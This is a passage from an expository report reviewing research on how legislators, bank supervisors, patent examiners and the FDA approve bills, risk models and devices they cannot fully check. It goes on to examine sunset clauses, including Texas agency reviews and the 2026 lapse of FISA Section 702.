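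Such colleagues had voted with the new committee member 73.5% of the time. After the appointment, the rate rose by an estimated 2.9 percentage points, or about four votes per two-year Congress. Fong multiplies this increase by the number of expert colleagues a typical member has and concludes that cue-taking decides 18.4% of all votes, with a plausible range of 5% to 32%. The calculation assumes that each expert changes a different set of votes. If several of them influence the same vote, the total is lower.

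The effect was clearest between members of opposite parties, where agreement rose by 4.5 points. Within a party it rose by 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Fong suggests that an expert from a member's own party usually recommends what the party already wants, so the advice changes nothing, while an expert from the other party is more likely to say something new. A warning from an opponent may be most useful when that opponent sometimes agrees. The opposite-party pairs in Fong's study had a record of cooperation, so the expert's advice was probably harder to dismiss than Democrats' objections to the AI clause in 2025.

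Fong does not test whether the followers voted more wisely. Members often seek a committee seat because their constituents have a stake in its subject, so the votes of those who follow them may reflect that interest as well as the members' expertise.

Zelizer also tested whether group discussion exposes errors that one colleague would pass on, in an experiment where a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills chosen at random. Members became more willing to support the bills they had discussed, and the increase was largest among those in the party opposite the sponsor's. But according to the online summary *Caucus Conversations Double Lawmaker Support, But Bills Rarely Change*, the discussions seldom led to changes in the text. The bills may have needed no changes, or the members may have used the time to reassure one another.

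### The House closes its research groups

From 1979 the US House of Representatives let certain caucuses, which it called legislative service organisations, use official money and office space and employ full-time staff. The best known, the Democratic Study Group, wrote analyses of bills that even some Republicans asked to see. Republicans abolished all of these organisations within days of taking control of the House in January 1995. Curry writes in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* that the party's leaders presented this as cutting waste.

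The abolition took staff away from only some members, so *Congressional capacity and the abolition of legislative service organizations* (2018) could compare members who had led these groups with similar members of the same party who had not, before and after 1995. The new majority could explain an equal loss of influence among both. But the author's LegBranch article, *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, reports that the former leaders lost more, on several measures of how well members advance their own bills. Leaders of the Democratic Study Group, for example, had been much better than other Democrats at getting bills out of committee, and most of that advantage disappeared. The article does not give the size of the loss.

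The comparison controls for whatever all Democrats lost when they went into the minority. It is less convincing if the group's leaders had more to lose than other Democrats, perhaps because they had been closer to the old committee chairs. The study adjusts for members' formal positions, but informal influence is harder to adjust for. The author also accepts that many other things changed in the House at the same time.

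The study also focuses on the wrong people for understanding how legislators approve bills they don't fully understand. Group leaders lost the staff who had helped them pass their own bills. Members who had only read the Democratic Study Group's analyses before voting lost those analyses, but many of these members are in the comparison group. If they made worse decisions after 1995, the study would not show it.

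### Experience and numbers

*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) used records from 1994 to 2013 to compare the total years that legislative staff in each House member's personal office had worked in Congress with the member's Legislative Effectiveness Score. The score, which averages 1 across members, counts how many of a member's bills reached each of five stages, from introduction to becoming law, and gives more weight to important bills.

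Across all members, more experienced staff went with slightly higher scores, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in nine even if experience made no difference. A press release from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, *Do Experienced Legislative Staff Promote Effective Lawmaking?*, nevertheless calls this "a clear positive relationship". The stronger results concern particular members and the longest-serving person in each office:

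| Members | Change in score with five more years of staff experience in total | Change in score if the most experienced staff member has five more years |
|---|---|---|
| All members | No clear change | 17% higher |
| Committee chairs | 14% higher | 36% higher |
| Members who are not chairs | No clear change | 14% higher |
| First-term members | 11% higher | Not reported |

Second-term members also seemed to benefit from experienced staff, but members in their third and fourth terms did not. Offices that employed more legislative staff, or spent more on them, did no better. An office seems to benefit more from one staffer who knows how the House works than from several who are still learning.

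One objection is that members who care most about passing laws also work hardest to keep good staff. Crosson and colleagues say they fully answer this by comparing each member with the same member in other terms. That comparison accounts for lasting differences between members, but not for a member who becomes more ambitious in a particular term and hires accordingly. It also does not apply to the first-term results, which have to compare one new member with another.

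Political scientists Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan followed staff who moved between offices. According to LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter*, members who had employed the same senior staff were more alike in effectiveness than otherwise expected. Sharing junior staff made no difference. This fits the finding about experience, though senior staff may also choose to move between offices that are already similar.

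All of these studies measure "effectiveness" by bills advanced, not by errors caught. If a staff analyst persuades the legislator she works for to drop a bad bill, his score falls. If she finds a dangerous clause in someone else's bill and he votes against it, his score does not change. Crosson and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out amendments, work behind the scenes and efforts to block legislation, where most of the checking would appear.

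The finding that the number of staff doesn't matter should not be applied to checking bills. Moving a bill through committee depends on knowing people and procedures, so one veteran may do it better than five newcomers. But several people can share the work of reading a long bill before a vote.

### Who fills the gap when staff are few

Crosson, Furnas and colleagues (2021), in *Partisan Competition and the Decline in Legislative Capacity among Congressional Offices*, found that the median House office spent 27.1% of its allowance on legislative staff in 1995–96 and 18.3% in 2013–14, with a similar decline in both parties. They argue that party leaders had taken over much of the drafting and negotiation, so ordinary members gained less from employing policy experts and put the money into publicity and help for constituents.

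This makes sense for a member who wants to be re-elected, but she still has to vote on what the leaders produce. With fewer analysts of her own, she depends more on the leaders' description of it. She also gets less help from elsewhere in Congress. The Republican majority of 1995 cut committee staff by a third, and the Federalist Society's *Rebuilding Congress' Policy Capacity* puts the losses over about 25 years at more than 1,000 committee posts and more than 2,500 posts at congressional support agencies.

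Those agencies are the closest thing Congress has to a shared staff of analysts. Cross and Gluck (2023) count nine nonpartisan institutions that Congress depends on, including the two offices of legislative counsel, which write most of the text of federal bills, and the Congressional Research Service. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost, and the Government Accountability Office examines how agencies spend money and run programmes. Each checks only part of what a member needs to know, so a member could have had an excellent estimate of the 2025 budget bill's cost and still not noticed its AI clause.

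State legislators often have much less support, and outside groups offer to provide it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes laws favourable to business, gives them model bills to introduce in their states. In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) argues that legislators use these drafts when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathise with business. He tested this with leaked internal documents that showed which states had enacted the council's bills in 1995 and who had sponsored them, as he explains in an LSE article (2014). According to his summary, *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity to gain an upper hand*, states were more likely to enact the bills if they spent less on their legislatures or had more conservative legislators.

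These budgets were not assigned at random. Voters who want a small government may choose both a low-budget legislature and laws that business likes, in which case hiring more staff would change the laws little. Resources still plausibly matter, because a finished draft saves the most work for legislators with the least help.

Copying is common, though it accounts for a small part of state law. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin used software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from the proposals, which amounts to fewer than two new laws per state per year. A copied bill may be better drafted than anything an overworked legislator could write alone. But its drafter works for someone else, and the legislators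 who most need such drafts are the least able to check them.

Legislators may be more careful when they can see who is advising them. In Zelizer's second experiment, an advocate from a veterans' group, rather than the caucus staffer, briefed some members. His *Supplementary Materials for "Is Position-Taking Contagious?"* (2018) estimates the effect of the advocate's briefings at 0.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the staffer's. Both estimates are so imprecise that the gap could be due to chance, but members would have had good reason to discount advice from someone whose job was to promote a cause. A model bill, by contrast, reaches legislators under a colleague's name. Researchers needed leaked documents to trace the council's bills, so many legislators who voted for them may not have known who wrote them.

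## Statistical studies of regulators approving models and technical files

Bank supervisors can test their decisions more easily than legislators, who may never learn whether a bill they voted for was a good one. If a bank's model predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default within a year, anyone with the loan records can count the defaults after a year. Several studies have used records of thousands of decisions to compare what regulators approved with what happened afterwards. Regulators do not choose at random which applications to approve or examine closely, so the findings depend heavily on which cases the researchers compare.

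### How a bank's model sets its capital

A bank lends mostly other people's money. Its capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, who take the first losses. If the capital runs out, depositors or taxpayers may have to pay, so regulators set a minimum. Shareholders generally prefer to hold less. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international rules. Its second set of rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, allowed a bank to calculate the minimum with either a standard approach or its own models.

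Under the standard approach, an unsecured loan of €10 million to a company without a credit rating has a risk weight of 100%. The bank must hold 8% of the weighted amount, or €800,000, in capital. A bank with an approved model instead estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and the Basel formula turns this estimate into a risk weight.

Under the formula, about 8.3% of borrowers with a predicted default rate of 0.38% would default in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. The formula subtracts the 0.38% expected in an ordinary year, because the bank should already have provided for those losses. In the simpler version of the approach, regulators assume that the bank loses 45% of what a defaulting borrower owes, which makes the remaining loss about 3.6% of the amount lent. Adjustments for the length of the loan and a general scaling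 factor raise this to 5.19%, so the bank must hold €519,000 of capital against €10 million of lending.

If the true default rate is 0.54%, the bank should hold €609,000. The requirement rises fastest when default rates are low, so a bank gains most by understating the risk of borrowers who already look safe. In the advanced version, the bank also chooses its own estimate of how much it would lose after a default.

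### What the supervisor examines

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors approved banks' internal models. A bank first gave the supervisor a plan for moving its loans to the model-based approach, one portfolio at a time. For each portfolio, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring and managing risk. It also needed enough data on how past loans had performed. Supervisors delayed approval when the data were thin or the results unsatisfactory.

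After approval, the bank had to validate each model every year and adjust it if its predictions did not match actual defaults. Loan officers could override a prediction they thought unreasonable, but the supervisor could demand a new model if officers did so too often.

Many banks have more than 100 such models, which together contain thousands of parameters. German supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and looked at them one at a time, which made it harder to notice a small error that many models shared. They also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, which would have indicated how risky the bank itself considered each loan.

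### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Because supervisors approved the models gradually, a bank would have some loans under approved models and others under models still awaiting approval. It reported predicted default rates for both, but only those from approved models affected its capital requirements. Behn and colleagues used this difference to study 45 German banks from 2008 to 2012. Their data, about 297,000 yearly records, came from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

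| Average | Loans under approved models | Loans awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Approved models predicted too few defaults in every year of the study, during both the recession and the recovery. Predictions that did not affect capital were close to the actual default rate or slightly too high.

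The two groups of loans might have differed for other reasons, such as the kinds of companies in them, so Behn and colleagues compared different banks' predictions for the same company in the same year. These should have been similar, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as in default on all of them. But predictions from approved models were 22% to 29% lower. Correcting an error of that size would raise the capital required for the median loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

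The errors were also larger where banks had more to gain. Among the quarter of loans with the lowest predictions, banks predicted a default rate of 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Banks with less spare capital predicted lower default rates for the same company than banks with more did. Behn and colleagues estimate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

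Some of the gap among the safest-looking loans would have appeared even if every bank had been honest, because sorting loans by predicted default rate puts many accidental underestimates in the lowest group. Most of the €34.7 billion comes from that group, so the figure is less certain. But the sorting cannot explain why predictions were too low on average across all the approved models.

#### How the error got past the supervisor

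Approved models ranked borrowers by risk more accurately than models still awaiting approval, so the supervisors' checks seem to have favoured models that rank well. But a model can rank every borrower correctly and still underestimate the risk of each one.

Predicted default rates for existing loans did not fall noticeably when a portfolio moved to the new approach. A supervisor could easily have spotted a sudden fall. But banks underestimated the 2009 default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less inclined to record unfavourable information that required judgment, such as doubts about a company's managers, once doing so increased the capital they needed.

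If so, the track record that banks had to show before approval was a poor guide, because they had built it up when a high predicted default rate did not raise their capital requirement. A supervisor who relies on such a record has to assume that the bank will use the model in the same way once the predictions affect how much capital it must hold.

#### What the interest rates suggest

Banks charged more for loans under approved models, even when they lent to the same company in the same year. They seem to have charged borrowers for risk that they did not report to the supervisor.

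The evidence counts against two innocent explanations for the low predictions. The first is that a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company may win that company's business by offering a better deal, so its loans would include many borrowers it had misjudged. But a bank making this mistake should charge less than its rivals, and these banks charged more. The second is that the loans under approved models tended to default together, which would justify a higher price without a higher average default rate. But Behn and colleagues found more defaults among these loans in good years as well as bad ones.

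The interest rates are the weakest part of the evidence. The register did not contain them, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and company accounts, and did so for only about 4% of the records. The rates may also reflect weak competition or loan terms missing from the data, and loan officers may have known things that the people running the model did not. The comparison within companies is good evidence that banks predicted fewer defaults where this saved them capital. It cannot show who intended that result, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud.

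The study also doesn't show that the supervisors' review was useless, because every model that affected capital had passed it and there were no unreviewed models to compare them with. Without the review, the predictions might have been much worse.

### Moving the supervisor further away

In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of roughly 130 large euro-area banks, while national authorities kept the smaller ones. The capital rules stayed the same for both groups. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used German loan records to study the effect of the change in supervisor.

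Before the change, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for loans to the same company, although they lost more on these loans. After it, the large banks' risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the small banks', and the difference disappeared. On a €10 million loan, a 7-point rise adds €56,000 of capital. Losses on the large banks' loans had not changed, so the loans had probably not become riskier.

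Something else might have affected only the large banks at that time, so Haselmann and colleagues also compared large banks with each other. The ECB supervises each one through a team that includes staff from the countries where the bank operates, so some teams contained fewer of the bank's former national supervisors. Banks whose teams had fewer of them reported higher risk weights, which supports the view that closeness had made supervision more lenient.

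But the ECB also appears to have known less about the banks. Among less risky loans, the large banks' models became worse at separating borrowers who would default from those who would not. The spread of the large banks' predictions also narrowed by 6% compared with the small banks. A supervisor who cannot tell whether a low prediction is justified may push all predictions upwards, which removes favouritism but makes the models less useful.

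Regulators in other fields also have to choose between reviewers who know the product well and reviewers who are independent of the applicant. The Boeing employees who reviewed the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator, for example, knew the aircraft well but worked for the company seeking approval. In a later review of research on bank models, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits banks' discretion. They add that national regulators have a reason to be lenient because they must also consider how well their own banks can compete abroad.

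Stricter supervision also had side effects. Haselmann and colleagues found that the large banks cut their lending by about 10% compared with small banks lending to the same company. Riskier borrowers moved to the small banks, which still had national supervisors. Small banks are easier to close if they fail, but they may be less able to manage the risk.

### Penalties and corrections

A regulator who cannot judge a model beforehand might instead penalize banks whose models turn out to be wrong. Regulators already do this with the models that banks use for market risk, the risk of losing money on shares, bonds and other things they trade. If losses exceed the model's estimates too often, the bank must increase its capital by up to a third, and the regulator may require it to change the model.

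This penalty can be too small to remove the gain from understating risk. The rules require a bank to hold capital of three times its reported risk, and the largest penalty raises the multiplier to four. On this simplified view, a bank with a true risk of €100 million should hold about €300 million. If it reports €70 million, it holds €210 million, or €280 million after the largest penalty, which is still less than an honest bank would hold. Understating risk by more than a quarter pays even if the supervisor notices, unless the supervisor also makes the bank replace its model.

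Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, argues that the penalties would work only if banks disliked risk more than they do, because a very cautious bank would improve a failing model to avoid the uncertainty of future penalties. Sizova collected reports of model changes at 17 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2019. Banks that had understated their risk more often were less likely to report moving to a model that required more capital. After the United States changed its rules in 2013 to capture market risk better, American banks reported 35% less risk and understated it 50% more.

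Seventeen banks is a small sample, and a bank's losses can exceed its estimates because markets were unusually turbulent. Still, Sizova found that banks with bad records were less likely to adopt stricter models, whereas a penalty that worked well should have made them more likely to do so.

ECB inspectors can also let a bank use a faulty model on condition that it holds extra capital until it fixes the fault, for example by multiplying all its predicted default rates by a set number. This makes it easier to object to a model, because inspectors do not have to choose between accepting it as it is and rejecting years of work.

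Beyer and Kund, in *Severity over quantity*, examined 267 ECB inspections of banks' models between 2014 and 2020 that ended with conditions attached. The conditions required more than €10 billion of extra capital in total, while the ECB's fines over the same period came to €44.3 million. Inspectors grade each fault from F1, the least serious, to F4. The number of F4 faults predicted how much capital the inspectors added, but the total number of faults did not. Serious faults concerned a model's input data more often than its other parts.

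This evidence is weaker than it looks, because inspectors who think a fault hides a lot of risk will probably both grade it F4 and require more capital for it. The study therefore shows that supervisors acted consistently, but it does not compare their judgments with later defaults. It does suggest that the number of faults found is a poor measure of a model or its reviewers. A reviewer with little time might also learn more by checking where the data came from than by studying the equations.

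### Limits that do not depend on the model

The argument for using models to set capital requirements is that rules that ignore risk encourage banks to take more of it. The first Basel rules, from 1988, required as much capital for a loan to a shaky company as for a loan to a sound one, even though the riskier loan earned more interest. In a hypothetical example from the Federal Reserve (2025), an economic shock makes a risky asset lose 10% of its value. A single capital requirement would have to be 10% to protect every bank, which is more than banks with safer assets need.

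The argument for simpler rules is that they work even if nobody understands the model. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without weighting them for risk. The blog Money and Banking points out that this makes it less vulnerable to misjudgments by both banks and supervisors. An output floor lets a bank use its model but limits how far the result can fall below the figure from the standard approach. The Basel Committee's 2017 agreement set the floor at 72.5% of that figure.

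The table applies these rules to an unsecured €10 million loan. The corrected figures use default rates of 0.54% and 0.53%, in line with the errors in the German data.

| Rule | Capital if the bank predicts 0.38% | Capital if the bank predicts 0.06% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approach | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| Internal model | €519,000 | €190,000 |
| Internal model with the default rate corrected | €609,000 | €610,000 |
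| Output floor of 72.5% | €580,000 | €580,000 |
| Leverage ratio of 3%, the Basel minimum | €300,000 | €300,000 |

In practice, the floor and the leverage ratio apply to a bank's total, not to each loan. If all of a bank's loans were like these, the floor would recover most of the missing capital even if no one found the fault in the model. The leverage ratio would help only with the larger error. But if the borrowers in the last column did default at a rate of 0.06%, the floor would make an honest bank hold three times the capital the formula requires, which would give it less reason to lend to them.

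In their 2025 review, Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules, such as leverage ratios, combined with high capital requirements. The German data partly support this view. They show that banks understated risk when doing so reduced the capital they had to hold, but not how the same banks would have behaved under a simpler rule. Some might have replaced safe loans with risky ones, as critics of the first Basel rules feared. Using both kinds of rule limits the damage from either, since a bank must then satisfy the stricter one.

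### The American guidance of 2026

Banks also use models for purposes other than capital, such as deciding who gets a loan. On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their guidance on managing such models, which two of them had issued in 2011 and the third adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance applies to other AI models, which would include a machine-learning system that estimates default rates.

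The most useful idea in it for approvers is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. The US aviation specialists whose managers overruled them had the expertise and independence but not the standing.

The guidance also allows for cases where reviewers cannot follow a model's theory. For some models, it may be more practical to compare the results with those of other models, or to find which inputs affect the output most. A bank that buys a model from a vendor may never see the code, but should still check how well the model performs. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, they can limit their use of the model or monitor it more closely.

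The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators let banks choose suitable controls for generative and agentic AI under their own risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

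### When reviewers have less time

Many regulators also have to decide quickly. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to reject it. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one is therefore supposed to grant the patent.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through successive promotions. Each promotion cuts the time allowed for an application by 10% to 15%, so the most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior. After being promoted, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019)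 reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications. Examiners at one senior grade had a grant rate 29% higher than those at a junior one.

Following the same examiners over time rules out the explanation that lenient examiners are more likely to be promoted. It does not fully separate the effect of having less time from the other changes that come with promotion. A more experienced examiner might, for example, recognise a good application faster or worry less about a supervisor's opinion.

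It is also harder to tell whether the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. If so, a rise in approvals when time is short means that more bad applications get through. They project that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. This would be an improvement only if examiners used the extra time to find real faults and not to reject good inventions.

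Time pressure led to approvals here because examiners approved any application in which they found nothing wrong. If applicants had to prove that their inventions deserved patents, the same time pressure would probably have led to more refusals. Jonathan Adler's advice that legislators vote no on bills they have not had time to understand would also make refusal the default. An institution that cannot give its reviewers more time can still choose whether a lack of time leads to mistaken approvals or mistaken refusals.

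### Recalls of AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices that use AI, most of which help doctors interpret scans. Under the main route to approval, described in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the manufacturer has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but does not have to test whether it benefits patients. The older device may have been approved in the same way, so a long series of comparisons can start from a device that nobody tested thoroughly.

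The FDA can learn from its approvals when manufacturers later recall faulty devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* counted 43 recalls among 903 AI devices, or 4.8%. Half the recalls came within about 1.2 years of approval. The final share will probably be higher, because the newest devices had had little time to fail.

Only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had reported studies of how they performed with patients. This alone does not show that such studies prevent recalls, because they might be just as rare among devices that stayed on the market. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* compared the two groups and found that missing information about clinical studies was one of the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of recall.

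This suggests that the FDA could treat a missing study as a warning sign, even if its officials cannot judge the software. It does not show that requiring a study would have prevented the recalls. Careful manufacturers may both run more studies and build better devices, in which case requiring a study from a careless one might change little.

Recalls are also an imperfect record of bad approvals. Manufacturers usually start them voluntarily, so a company that watches its products closely may recall more of them than one that ignores complaints. If a device misses a few more tumours than a doctor would have without it, nobody may notice. To detect this, the FDA would need to know what would have happened to the same patients without the device, whereas bank supervisors can count defaults.

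## Legislative records on sunset clauses

A regulator can usually withdraw its approval of a device or a bank's model, but it may never review that approval unless somebody reports a problem. A sunset clause makes legislators vote again if they want to keep a law. The records of American legislatures help show when legislators also learn something before the second vote.

### What happens if nobody acts

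In 1789 the First Congress debated whether its new import duties should expire. Some members thought an expiry date unnecessary, because a later Congress could always repeal the duties. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, recounts this debate and points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if no new law is enacted. The House, the Senate and the president can each obstruct a new bill, which protects a permanent law from repeal but lets any of them stop the renewal of a temporary one.

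| What expires | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law | The Sedition Act of 1798 | The law ends |
| Single powers within a law | Some surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001 | Those powers end and the rest of the law continues |
| An agency, after a scheduled review | Most state agencies in Texas | The agency closes |
| An authorisation to spend money | Many US federal programmes | The programme continues if Congress still funds it |

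A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, and this default can decide whether the law survives. Opponents of a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons, part of a 1994 crime law, did not need the votes to repeal it. The ban lapsed in 2004 even though some members of Congress had proposed making it permanent.

*Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) describes sunset laws for agencies as combining a threat of termination with a framework for reviewing past performance. The framework is needed because an expiry date alone does not make anyone study how a law has worked. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had some version by 1982. Several later repealed or substantially changed theirs.

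### How expiry might draw out better information

Gersen gives three reasons why a temporary law may lead to better decisions. The simplest is that legislators will know more by the time they vote again. This matters most when the first decision is likely to be wrong. If that decision was right, the second vote takes time and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

Sunset clauses can also limit the effects of panic. After a terrorist attack or a plane crash, people tend to overestimate the risk of another, and legislators may be unable to resist demands for action. A temporary law lets them act without committing the country for decades. It also gives people time to calm down before the next vote, though it does not itself correct their beliefs about the risk.

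Gersen's third reason concerns lobbyists, who often know more than legislators about the industries they represent. An industry that needs a renewal in five years has a reason not to mislead legislators now, because they can punish it later. In the simplest models of expert advice, the expert and the decision-maker meet only once, so the decision-maker cannot punish the expert later.

These benefits depend on what legislators do with the extra time. Gersen acknowledges that they may pass a law carelessly because it is temporary. A lobbyist has little to fear at renewal if nobody compares what he said five years earlier with what happened. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar 2011) denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

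### Texas reviews its agencies

Texas has one of the longest records of scheduled reviews. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission (2008), which the state legislature created in 1977, described itself as a legislative body of 12 members that reviewed more than 150 agencies every 12 years. That is about 25 agencies for each of the legislature's regular sessions, which take place every two years. Most courts and universities are exempt, according to the commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*

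The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) sets out the steps of a sunset review. The agency first evaluates itself, so the commission's staff start from a document whose drafter has an obvious interest in surviving. The staff then make their own analysis of the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

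The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (equal to 7% of the reviews) and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work (9%). Most reviews left the agency in existence. But the number of closures is a poor measure of the effect of reviews, just as the number of no votes is a poor measure of the effect of company boards. The commission says about 80% of its recommendations have become law. This could mean that the staff's proposals are good, or that the staff propose what legislators will accept.

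The commission estimates that its reviews have produced $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, or $17 for every $1 the state has spent on the commission since 1985. That works out to spending of about $65 million over four decades, or $1.6 million a year, enough for a small office of analysts. The savings are less certain than the spending, because legislators might have made some of the same cuts without a review. Cutting a service is also a gain only if the service was worth less than the money saved.

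The threat of closure is also not credible for an agency that the state needs. In 2009 the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed, and legislators had to return for a short special session to keep the department open, according to the Texas Comptroller. The deadline forced them to act, but closing the department was still not a serious option. When closure would be that harmful, legislators may accept almost any bill that prevents it.

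### Surveillance powers that expire

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set several of its new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen notes that Congress renewed most of them in March 2006, after an intense debate and a three-month extension.

One of these powers, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records. Congress renewed it more than once while the National Security Agency was secretly using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, exposed the programme in 2013. Section 215 was due to expire again on 1 June 2015, so its supporters had to pass a bill to keep it, whereas if it had been permanent, its critics would have had to pass one to change it. The power lapsed for a day before Congress restored it in the USA Freedom Act, which banned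 bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal.

Snowden's disclosures, not the earlier sunset deadlines, exposed the programme. Legislators who objected could then use the next deadline to act on what they had learned.

#### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in force since 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than issuing a separate order for each target. The agencies also collect messages between these foreigners and Americans, and Congress has long argued over whether officials should need a warrant to search for the Americans' messages. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to the government, Section 702 supplies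 material for over 60% of the president's daily briefing.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. The House voted down a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one that President Trump wanted, so Congress extended the power to 30 April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026) reports that the bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about searches for Americans' information. The Senate declined to take it up, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and the two houses agreed the next day to extend the power to 12 June. On 11 June the House failed to pass another extension, and Section 702 lapsed for the first time.

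The final dispute over extending Section 702 had little to do with how well it worked, though Congress was not rubber-stamping it. The American Subcontractors Association's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* reports that Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting director of national intelligence. Trump tied his own support to an election bill. *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that favours new limits, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. A deadline gives everyone whose vote is needed a chance to ask for something, even if it is unrelated to the law.

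The lapse also changed less than it seemed to. Existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and members of Congress say the court issued one in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies still have to comply. The Brennan Center for Justice points out that when Yahoo refused after an earlier law lapsed in 2008, the court ordered it to hand over the data. After March 2027, the government would generally have to persuade the court that each target was a foreign power or its agent.

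This grace period lets Congress negotiate without an immediate loss of intelligence, so members can refuse a poor renewal more safely than they could refuse to fund a transport department. But it also protects the agencies from most of the effects of delay, which gives them less reason to accept new limits.

During the debate, the public still lacked important evidence, the court's March order. Tom Cotton and Mark Warner, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had asked the government to declassify it within 15 days, but the government does not appear to have published it by 22 June.

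In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Warner and Jim Himes, his counterpart in the House, wanted to restore it before the new Congress met in January. One proposal was to put the renewal in the annual defence bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), Congress had not settled the matter by 18 November.

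A sunset clause guarantees a vote on renewal, but leaders can include the renewal in a larger bill. Members who dislike Section 702 could vote against a separate renewal, but if leaders combined it with the defence bill, they would have to weigh their objection against the whole defence programme. House members faced the same difficulty with the AI clause in the 2025 budget bill.

### Authorisations that lapse while the money continues

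Congress normally approves spending in two steps. One law authorises a programme and may specify how much Congress expects to spend on it, often for a fixed number of years. A separate appropriation then provides the money. When an authorisation expires, the committee that oversees the programme is supposed to review it and propose a new authorisation.

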